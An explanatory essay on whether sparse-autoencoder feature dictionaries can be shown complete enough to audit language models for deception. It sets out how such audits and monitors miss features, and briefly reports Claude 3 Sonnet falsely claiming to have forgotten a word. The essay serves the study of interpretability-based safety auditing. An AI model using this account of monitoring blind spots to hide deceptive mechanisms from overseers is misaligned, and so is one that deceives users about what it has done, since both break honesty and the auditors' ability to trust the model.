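# Certifying that a feature dictionary misses nothing relevant to safety

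## What a feature dictionary is and what it would mean for one to be complete

A feature dictionary is a list of directions in a neural network's internal activity, learned from examples of that activity. Each direction is meant to represent one concept that the network uses. Feature dictionaries are part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their inner workings. Dictionaries for language models grew from thousands of entries in 2023 to more than thirty million in 2024.

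Researchers hope to use feature dictionaries for safety auditing, among other things. An auditor would search a model's dictionary for entries related to deception, manipulation or sabotage, and check when they become active. Any such entry gives the auditor something to investigate. If there are none, the model may not represent these concepts, or the dictionary may be missing the entries for them. To discount the second possibility, the auditor needs some reason to think the dictionary is complete, at least for the concepts that matter to safety.

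### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for the token, called an activation. This vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. Later layers work from these vectors, so anyone who could read them could in principle follow what the model is doing.

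The units that such a reader would want are called features, but the word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may track a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. The third, which they used without being too attached to it, counts a property as a feature if a large enough network would reliably have a neuron for that property alone. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) still found no satisfying formal definition.

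Whether a dictionary is complete depends on how "feature" is defined. If features are only the properties that humans understand, a dictionary could list all of them and still omit what an auditor most needs to know about. A wider definition is therefore more useful for an audit: a feature is any property or variable that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found it.

A good deal of evidence suggests that networks represent features as directions. In word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen", as if gender were a direction one could travel along. On this picture an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is roughly a weighted sum,

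$$\mathbf{x} \approx a_1\mathbf{g}_1 + a_2\mathbf{g}_2 + \dots$$

where $\mathbf{g}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is the strength with which it is present. Researchers dispute whether all features take this form or only some do, a distinction that Sharkey and colleagues credit to Smith, and a list of directions can be complete only if all of them do.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Networks seem to use this to represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions, with directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed it in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to represent five artificial features in two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually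 present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap reduces accuracy because an active feature also registers faintly as its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together, so the loss stays small.

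Language is full of rare features. Elhage and colleagues remark that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up in far less than one token in a million, including several of the paper's authors.

Without superposition, each unit of a suitable layer could carry one feature, and listing the features would be no harder than listing the units. Superposition makes a single unit respond to several unrelated things, and nothing in the architecture shows where the features are. A researcher also can't find the features one at a time and subtract each from the activation, because removing one direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. The 2022 demonstration used toy networks. As of the 2025 review, it was still an open question whether superposition is literally true of large models or only a useful way to think about them.

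### The sparse autoencoder

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) supposes that every activation is a sum of a few unknown directions $\mathbf{g}_j$. The goal is to learn a set of directions such that every $\mathbf{g}_j$ is nearly equal to one of them. A dictionary that met this goal would be complete in this sense, but we can't check this during training because nobody has the $\mathbf{g}_j$ to compare with.

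The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network with one wide hidden layer. It turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each position in the list is called a latent. A latent may or may not match a feature the model uses, but many papers call latents "features", which encourages readers to assume that every latent does.

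Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their encoder computes the activity of latent $i$ as

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, a vector of $D$ numbers. The vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, also of $D$ numbers, is the pattern to which the latent responds, and the dot product measures how well the activation matches it. The number $b_i$ is a learned offset that sets how good the match must be. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so a latent with a poor match is exactly off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

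$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$F$ is the number of latents, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned constant vector, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. The directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ together are the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\;\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2 \;\right]$$

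The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ stands for the average over the training activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the squared length of the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$ because otherwise training could make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler version in which the encoder and decoder had the same weights and every direction had length one, so the penalty was proportional to the sum of the activities.

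The two terms conflict because activating more latents improves the reconstruction but raises the penalty. Training balances the two, which leaves few latents active at a time. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

The loss doesn't measure whether a dictionary has captured the model's features, let alone the dangerous ones. An autoencoder achieves a low loss by reconstructing typical activations sparsely. A feature that is present once in ten million tokens barely affects the average loss, however important it would be to an auditor, so a low loss is weak evidence that a dictionary is complete. Templeton and colleagues describe the loss as a proxy and say that it isn't clear what the true objective would be.

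A newly trained latent is just a direction and a rule for when it is active. To make it interpretable, researchers usually have a language model read passages on which the latent is strongly active and write a short description, called the label.

### Where the wish for a complete list came from

In a section of *Toy Models of Superposition* called "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues explain why superposition matters for safety. They want confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they admit that it is unclear how to show this. They argue that being able to go through every feature would help, because it would allow statements that begin "for all features in this network". Researchers could then begin to say that certain circuits, meaning connected groups of features that carry out some computation, do not exist in the model. A full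 list of features would also guard against "unknown unknowns", the dangers nobody thought to test for, because it would contain them anyway.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by one of the same authors, returns to this idea. Olah wants safety claims of the form "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally deals with expected values over a distribution of inputs, but such a claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the distribution.

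Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts and finds no lie. If the prompts are a fair random sample of future use, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of lying is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that answers a million prompts a day could lie about 300 times a day and stay within that bound. The bound also covers only prompts like those in the sample. If a model lies only after a particular phrase, or only once it has access to a bank account, tests without the phrase or the account can't limit how often it lies under those conditions, however many tests the developer runs.

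A list of a model's features is attractive because nobody can check every possible input. A model has many features, but if they produce all of its behaviour, checking each one would also cover inputs that no tester has tried. Olah himself calls this a vague and highly speculative idea that would need solutions to both superposition and the size of modern networks.

Cunningham and colleagues call this ambition "enumerative safety" and trace it to the 2022 paper. The aim is to explain a model's computations in a way people can understand, using a complete list of its features, and so guarantee that the model will not perform dangerous behaviours such as deception. They call this a dream and hope that their autoencoders are a step towards it. Sharkey and colleagues think weaker versions may be achievable sooner. For example, if researchers could identify all the components of a network and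 saw that none related to biological weapons, they could predict that the model is probably unable to explain how to make one.

Deception is a harder case than weapons because the absence of such a feature is the wrong thing to hope for. The "Strategic Picture" notes in a footnote that a model that needs to represent the world will represent unsavoury behaviour too. Any model trained on novels and court reports has a use for the concept of a lie. Templeton and colleagues found latents for secrecy, manipulation and treacherous turns in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned readers not to infer much from them, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in a capable language model should probably conclude that the dictionary is incomplete.

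A statement about the roles features play would reassure an auditor, for instance that none of the model's deception features takes part in the circuits that decide what it tells the user. Such a statement also requires the full list of features, because a single unlisted one is enough to make it false. The auditor is therefore looking for a "sign of deception" in the form of a latent that is active when the model itself deceives, or that helps cause the deception, rather than any latent that represents the concept.

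*Critiques of Interpretability*, a section of an AI safety textbook, objects to enumerative safety because risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features. This objection counts more against treating a list with no dangerous features as proof of safety than against treating it as one piece of evidence. For an auditor who uses the list as evidence, the strength of that evidence still depends on how complete the dictionary is.

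### The completeness claim and its parameters

No dictionary is complete without qualification. The claim has to name a model, a set of layers, a range of inputs, a set of features and a standard of detection, and it can hold for one choice and fail for the next. Written out, it reads:

The dictionaries for layers $L$ of a model $M$ are complete for a feature set $S$ on inputs $X$ if at least one latent in them detects each feature in $S$. A latent detects a feature if its activity exceeds a threshold $\tau$ on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the inputs in $X$ where the feature is present, and on at most a share $\delta$ of those where it is absent.

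The condition on absent features rules out a latent that is always on, which would otherwise count as detecting every feature. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the claim covers every input in $X$. Any larger value makes it a claim about an average again, with the same weakness. The definition could also allow a small group of latents to detect a feature together. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state would jointly pick out New York City. The auditor would then have to know which combination to watch.

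The claim can fail because of any one of its parameters, such as the model version. The 2024 dictionaries are specific to version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, as released on 4 March 2024, and any further training produces a different $M$. Current practice is less strict about versions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the dictionary analyses used various early versions of the model, so the behaviours they illustrate may not be representative of the final one. The same summary also lists as a limitation that the autoencoders may be too small to capture all relevant features.

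Templeton and colleagues studied only the middle of the network. A dictionary built there cannot contain what the model computes in later layers, and they also believe that many features are spread across several layers.

The range of inputs matters because a dictionary reflects the text it was trained on. The Sonnet dictionaries were trained on text that included no conversations in the format people use with the model, which is where an auditor would expect deception to happen. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kissane and others in which dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat text had them. However, latents that the Sonnet team had learned from text alone also responded to relevant images, so a latent can work on inputs very different from its training data. Whether a given latent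 does so has to be tested. Elhage and colleagues had already insisted that an account useful for safety must hold outside the training distribution as well as within it.

The feature set $S$ is the hardest parameter to specify. If $S$ is a list that the auditor writes down in advance (lying to the user, sabotaging code, hiding an ability), the claim is testable in principle, and the dictionary's coverage is the share of the list for which it has a detecting latent. But such a list leaves out features nobody has thought of, and catching those was half the reason for wanting an enumeration. If $S$ is instead every safety-relevant feature in the model, known or not, the claim is the one an auditor wants, but nobody can check it item by item. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet contains, or of how they would know that they had found them all. They thought it quite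 likely that they were orders of magnitude short.

Errors also depend on the threshold $\tau$. In the same dictionaries, strong activity usually fitted the label, but weak activity fitted it less well. For example, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was faintly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A low $\tau$ lets in false alarms of this sort, but setting it high causes misses.

### Four ways to overlook a feature

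An audit can miss a feature because the dictionary has no latent for it. When Templeton and colleagues examined the latents near their Golden Gate Bridge latent, they found a group about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries. The smallest dictionary had no such group there, and none of its nearest latents seemed related, so nothing in it would have alerted a reader to the omission.

A latent may also exist but fail to activate in some cases where its feature is present. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that responds to apostrophes except those in "I'll" and "don't", which other latents respond to. An auditor who watches only one latent for lying will miss any kind of lie that latent doesn't respond to. These misses are also hard to measure. An auditor can read the text that activates a latent and judge whether the concept is there, but measuring how often the latent misses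 the concept requires a representative sample of text that contains it, which the Sonnet team had trouble producing.

A latent can also be active but have the wrong label. In the 2023 work, a second language model predicted each latent's activity from its label alone, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. One of the first five latents in a dictionary was labelled "actions performed by a subject or object" and scored −0.11, slightly worse than the score of zero expected from a label with no predictive value. Labelling has improved since. Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 that the text that strongly activated four latents matched their labels very well, but they had picked those four because their meanings were straightforward, so the result is weak evidence about millions of others.

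Lastly, a latent can be labeled correctly and still not be flagged as relevant to safety. The Sonnet dictionaries were too large to read through, so the researchers searched them with specially chosen prompts. In one case they asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which it cannot do. One of the latents active just before the answer was for internal conflicts and dilemmas, so an auditor searching the labels for "lie" or "deception" would have missed it. When the researchers forced that latent to twice its normal maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not really forget.

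A missing latent and a silent latent are gaps in the dictionary, and only a better dictionary can close them. Someone else using the same dictionary can correct a wrong label or an unflagged one, because these are errors in reading it. Completeness, as defined above, concerns only the gaps. An auditor who finds nothing cannot tell from that result alone which of these four problems occurred, if any.

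### What an all-clear is worth

Suppose experience with similar models suggests a 10% chance that the audited model has a deceptive mechanism, and assume for simplicity that the audit never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the mechanism. An audit that catches 60% of mechanisms flags 60 models and clears the other 940, of which 40, or about 4.3%, are deceptive. An audit that catches 99% clears 901 models, of which one, or about 0.11%, is deceptive.

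In general, with prior probability $p$ and catch rate $c$, the probability of a deceptive mechanism after a silent audit is

$$P(\text{mechanism} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1 - p\,c}$$

| Catch rate | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40% | 4.3% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |

At a catch rate of 60%, an all-clear cuts the risk by a little more than half, which is a small reduction for the work of reviewing a dictionary with millions of entries. A rate this low is plausible, since Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in the largest Sonnet dictionary, even though the model could name all of them.

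The catch rate is the product of four probabilities: that the dictionary has a latent for the mechanism, that the latent is active at the right moment, that its label is right, and that somebody flags it. An audit that succeeds 90% of the time at each step catches about 66% of mechanisms. To catch 99%, it would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time at each step. Gaps in the dictionary also limit the catch rate. If only 60% of deceptive mechanisms have a latent that responds to them, the auditor's catch rate is still 4.3% even with perfect labels and tireless readers.

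If we assume no false alarms, one latent that tracks the model's own deception proves that the mechanism is there, even if the dictionary lacks much else. Finding no such latent proves little unless we know how often the audit would catch a deceptive mechanism that was present. That catch rate has to come from other evidence. A rate for concepts in general is not enough, because a dictionary can have a latent for nearly every common concept and still do badly on rare ones.

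## Why receptive-field matches and interpretability scores cannot show completeness

Researchers usually defend a dictionary by showing that its latents resemble something familiar, or that a language model can describe them well enough to predict when they will be active. This is good evidence about the latents in the dictionary, but an auditor also needs evidence about the features that have no latent, which is hard to get by inspecting latents.

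### The criterion from visual neuroscience

Long before anyone trained a dictionary on a language model, neuroscientists judged learned dictionaries by how closely their features resembled the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1. This is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each V1 cell responds to a small patch of the visual field, and many respond best to a particular pattern there, such as an edge at a certain angle. The patch and the pattern together make up the cell's receptive field, which experimenters measure by recording from the cell while showing the animal different images.

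In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to rebuild small pieces of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned elements, with a penalty that kept most of the weights near zero. Sparse autoencoders make the same trade between reconstruction and sparsity. The learned elements were short, oriented stripes of various sizes, much like the receptive fields of the "simple cells" in V1. The training used no data from any brain, so the result showed that such patterns could arise from the statistics of natural scenes.

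The match showed that sparse coding of natural images is enough to produce elements like those in a real visual system. According to Olshausen's later summary, models of this kind account for many of the response properties of cells at the lower levels of the visual cortex. But the comparison tests only whether each learned element resembles some recorded cell, not whether every cell has a corresponding element. Cells that nobody recorded and responses that nobody modelled therefore cannot count against the match.

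Olshausen and Field knew this. Olshausen's slides for a 2004 book chapter with Field, titled *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, list as a main point that much about V1's function remained unknown. In 2005 the two published a review called *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* The explained share can be as small as 15% because experimenters have characterised only some of the cells, and models explain only part of how those cells respond. For example, if experimenters had characterised 40% of the cells and models explained 35% of the variation in those cells' responses, together they would account for 14% of the area's activity.

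The unexplained part may also differ from the explained part. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared models that predict the activity of V1 cells in macaques. Models built from the classical stripe-like filters did much worse than models built from more complex shapes, and the gap was larger for cells that prefer complex patterns.

A language model has no recorded cells to compare latents with, so people compare them with human concepts instead. Recognising a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge shows that the method can find real concepts, but nobody can recognise a feature for which humans have no concept.

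### How interpretability scoring works

Nobody can inspect millions of latents by eye, so researchers have automated the inspection. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version:

1. They drew 200 latents at random from the dictionary, leaving out "dead" ones with an activation frequency below one in a million.
2. For each latent they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly.
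3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read these passages and wrote a label, such as "math expressions".
4. They put together 100 test passages, 50 that activated the latent at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not.
5. A separate GPT-4o-mini read the label and predicted, for each test passage, whether the latent would be active.

The latent's score is the share of correct predictions. In the notation of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025),

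$$s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_m = y_m\right]$$

where $M$ is the number of test passages, $y_m$ is 1 if the latent is active in passage $m$ and 0 if it isn't, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the prediction. The bracketed expression counts 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. With equal numbers of active and silent passages, guessing scores 0.5.

The method is cheap. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million latents of the small model GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. It also detects real differences between models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied a similar procedure to the neurons of two kinds of language model. Neurons in an ordinary dense model scored 0.565 on average, barely better than guessing, while those in a model built for sparse activity scored 0.866.

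A high score shows that the label predicts the latent's activity on passages like those in the test. If a latent labelled "attempts to conceal information" scores 0.95 and becomes active during an audit, the auditor has good reason to look closer. But the score depends on the choice of passages. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found significantly lower scores when they tested labels only on random fragments than when they also included the fragments with the strongest activity, and they considered the random fragments the truer test.

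### Why a missing feature cannot lower the average

Researchers grade a whole dictionary by averaging the scores of its latents, or of a random sample of them. This average leaves out any feature that has no latent.

Suppose a model has exactly 100 features, and a dictionary has latents that detect 90 of them. Fifty of these latents score 0.95 for interpretability and the other 40 score 0.60, perhaps because their features are harder to put into words. The mean score is 0.79. Deleting the 40 lower-scoring latents would raise the mean to 0.95 but cut coverage from 90% to 50%. Adding latents for the ten missing features would raise coverage to 100%, but if they also scored 0.60, the mean would fall.

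| Dictionary | Latents | Mean score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 0.79 | 90% |
| Weaker 40 deleted | 50 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Missing 10 added | 100 | 0.78 | 100% |

Developers don't delete latents to improve a score, but they could easily make the same mistake without noticing if they train several dictionaries and keep the one with the best average.

Dictionaries can also find different features yet have similar interpretability scores. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared three kinds of autoencoder on the open model Qwen3-8B, sampling 1,000 latents from each, and found that 20.1%, 21.3% and 19.2% were interpretable. The paper concludes that its new designs are better at discovering features but do not make individual features more legible. If that is right, interpretability scores would not have detected the improvement. The percentages are also not directly comparable with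 scores from other papers, because this one used a different test and counted a latent as interpretable only above a fixed threshold.

Other common metrics also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard suite for evaluating sparse autoencoders, and advised against using two of its metrics. The rest were noisier and worse at telling dictionaries apart than researchers had assumed.

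### Specificity and sensitivity

Even when a feature has a latent, the score measures only half of what an auditor needs. A latent's specificity (precision, in statistics) is the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. Its sensitivity (recall) is the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present.

Suppose lying occurs in 1,000 of a million passages, and a latent fires on 100 of those and nowhere else. Its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is 10%, so an auditor who relied on it would overlook 90% of the passages that contain lying. The scoring procedure would still rate it nearly perfect. All 50 active test passages contain lying. The 50 silent ones are drawn at random from the remaining 999,900, of which only 900 contain lying, so there is about a 4% chance that the test includes any of the latent's misses.

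In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which a latent fired, without any label, and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new passages on which it fires.

They tried this on a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The quality of the new passages does not seem to explain these low values. Human judges, who didn't know which passages had activated a latent, rated 79% of those that had not as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had.

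The 6% failure rate applies to a favourable selection of latents. Tian and colleagues could test only latents that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and kept firing in shortened passages, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. A latent for a model's own deception would probably fire rarely and might depend on a long stretch of conversation, so it could fail to meet both conditions.

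The measure is also relative to the latent's own examples. A latent that fires only on lies about money gets a perfect score if it fires on ten new lies about money. The auditor cares about its sensitivity to lies in general, which could be far lower.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same trend in all seven kinds of autoencoder they tried. An auditor who uses a larger dictionary to capture missing features may therefore get more latents, but ones that are less reliable on average.

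### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

If interpretability scores measured how well a dictionary captures what a model has learned, they should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on each trained model and on three randomised versions of it. The first version had the weights from before training. In the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the tables that link tokens to vectors. As a control, they fed the trained model random vectors in place of its input, using a new vector each time a token occurred so that no token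 had a consistent representation.

They scored 100 latents from each dictionary using fuzzing, in which a language model reads a latent's label and passages with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models.

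A random network has not learned a concept of deception or anything else that training would have produced, so no dictionary for it can contain any of these. A dictionary can therefore have a good average score without containing any learned features.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders blamed the metric. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter explained that dictionaries for random networks still contain latents that respond to a single token. Such latents score well because "active on this token" is about the easiest label to predict from. The thread also quotes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. The dictionary contained many single-token latents, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

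The measurements of Heap and colleagues support this explanation. In trained models, the activity of a typical latent was spread over an increasingly wide range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the features there are more abstract. In the randomised models, the latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues allow that dictionaries for trained models may capture something extra, and claim only that the average score fails to show it. The defenders' reply is a convincing defence of the method, but it makes the score look worse as a test of completeness. If easy latents can keep the average high, a dictionary can score well while lacking most of the abstract features, which surely include deception.

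Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the autoencoder. In their mildest version, each latent started with a random direction, and its cosine similarity to that direction had to stay at or above 0.8 during training. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) These dictionaries had a mean interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones of the same type.

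That result is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it appears. A direction that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, which is a strong match in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's patterns at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so learning contributes something. They criticize the evaluation methods and explicitly don't reject sparse autoencoders.

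### Latents that match a feature and never fire

Researchers don't need labels when they know a feature's true direction, as they do in artificial networks. They find the latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the feature, and count the feature as recovered if the similarity exceeds a threshold, often 0.90. This is the same kind of matching used for receptive fields, but it starts from the features, so it can in principle reveal a feature that the dictionary is missing.

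This test is weak because it compares only decoder directions, while the encoder determines when a latent fires. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) includes a control that separates the two by shuffling the encoder's weights among the latents and leaving every decoder direction in place. Each latent's decoder direction then has a cosine of exactly one with the original, but the latent may fire on different inputs.

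Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for the same mismatch in autoencoders that nobody had tampered with. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 artificial features into eight dimensions. The network dropped the ten least important and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained two autoencoders on its activations, each with 128 latents. The good one allowed four latents to be active at a time, and the deliberately poor one allowed 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal ran 500 inputs that contained only that feature and recorded how often the closest latent fired. A latent that never fires for a feature is useless for monitoring that feature, and switching the latent off changes nothing.

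In the good autoencoder, two of the 22 closest latents (9%) never fired, although both had a cosine above 0.999. In the poor one, 17 of 22 (77%) never fired. The abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed the 0.90 threshold, which overstates the finding. The 17 are out of all 22 closest matches, including poor ones, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as above the threshold, at 0.92. When Bal retrained both autoencoders with a stricter, repeatable procedure, 18 features passed the threshold in the poor one, and the latents for three of them (17%) never fired. In the good one, two of 22 again never fired. These rates are rough at best because they come from one toy network and one training run per autoencoder.

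The two failures in the good autoencoder occurred because the toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8. The autoencoder learned one latent for the line they share. Because an encoder of this type sets negative values to zero, the latent fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, as is common, so it counted the latent as a match for both features. If a model stored candour and deceit as such a pair, an auditor could have a latent that matched deceit almost perfectly but fired only when the model was candid.

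In the repeat run, opposite pairs account for every silent match above the threshold in both autoencoders. Keeping the sign would therefore have removed these errors, and the 9% is mostly a reason not to ignore it. In the original run of the poor autoencoder, the errors came mainly from latents repeatedly failing to get one of the 13 available places, which keeping the sign doesn't fix.

Bal also found that forcing the shared latent to a negative value raised feature 8 in the output about 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. Someone who tested the latent only by steering would have concluded that it worked, but would have been wrong to use it as a monitor.

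Bal made a first attempt on a real model, testing 83 concepts with a published dictionary for GPT-2. The concepts' true directions in GPT-2 are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from eight passages with the concept and eight without, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the latent for one of them never fired, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

Checking whether a latent fires takes little work given inputs known to contain the feature. An experimenter can generate as many of these inputs as needed for a toy network, but auditors of a real model can collect them only for features they have already thought of.

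## How a feature ends up missing from the dictionary

The usual remedy for missing features is a larger dictionary. This works when features are missing because they are rare, though it takes more compute. It does little about several other causes and makes at least one of them worse, so an auditor needs some idea of why a feature might be missing before adding latents.

### Rare features

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training tends to use them where they reduce the loss most. If a feature is present on a share $p$ of tokens with typical strength $a$, a latent for it reduces the average squared error by roughly $p\,a^2$. A latent for a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens therefore reduces the error a hundred times as much as a latent for an equally strong feature that occurs once in ten million.

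In 2024 Templeton and colleagues measured where the cut-off falls. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), estimated how often each name occurred in the training text, and checked which concepts had a latent. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had one, but rarely mentioned elements did not. In all three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of alive latents (those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens).

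| Latents | Share dead | Alive latents | Even chance slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

If the pattern holds at larger sizes, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. Templeton and colleagues expect the necessary training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, and the computation grows with the product of the two. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would then take about 7,000 times as much computation. They thought finding every feature in every layer would take far more computation than training the model itself, and called that untenable.

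The rule comes from one model and from concepts that a single word can name. A concept such as "the assistant is hiding its reasons from the user" has no single word to count, so nobody knows how frequent it is. The dictionaries' training text also resembled Sonnet's, so it is unclear whether the rule depends on a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training data or in the model's.

Several latents may still jointly represent a feature that fell below the cut-off, as in the New York City example, but an auditor who reads latents one at a time will miss it.

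Enlarging the dictionary also has limits. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) points out that an infinitely large dictionary with one latent active at a time could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still give no useful insight into the model.

### Text in which the feature never occurs

A feature can be common when people use the model but rare in the text used to train the dictionary. Chat assistants routinely refuse harmful requests, but such refusals are rare on web pages, and the training data for the Sonnet dictionaries included no chat-formatted text.

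In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters for refusal. They used a method from earlier work to find a "refusal direction" in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model. They averaged the model's activations at the end of 64 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 64 harmless ones. A good dictionary ought to contain the resulting direction.

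Kissane and colleagues then trained two dictionaries with identical settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of text. One used the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other used a million chatbot conversations. They passed the harmful and harmless activations through each dictionary and recomputed the refusal direction from the reconstructions. The chat dictionary came much closer to the original direction. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary. Both kinds of text were in the model's chat format during training, so the format alone can't explain these results.

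The two latents that contributed most in the chat dictionary were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the Pile dictionary, the top latent was often active at the end of the assistant's answers, and the next was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. An auditor would not connect either with refusal. This problem is hard to detect from the standard quality figures, because the Pile dictionary still explained 75% of the variance in activations on chat text, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary.

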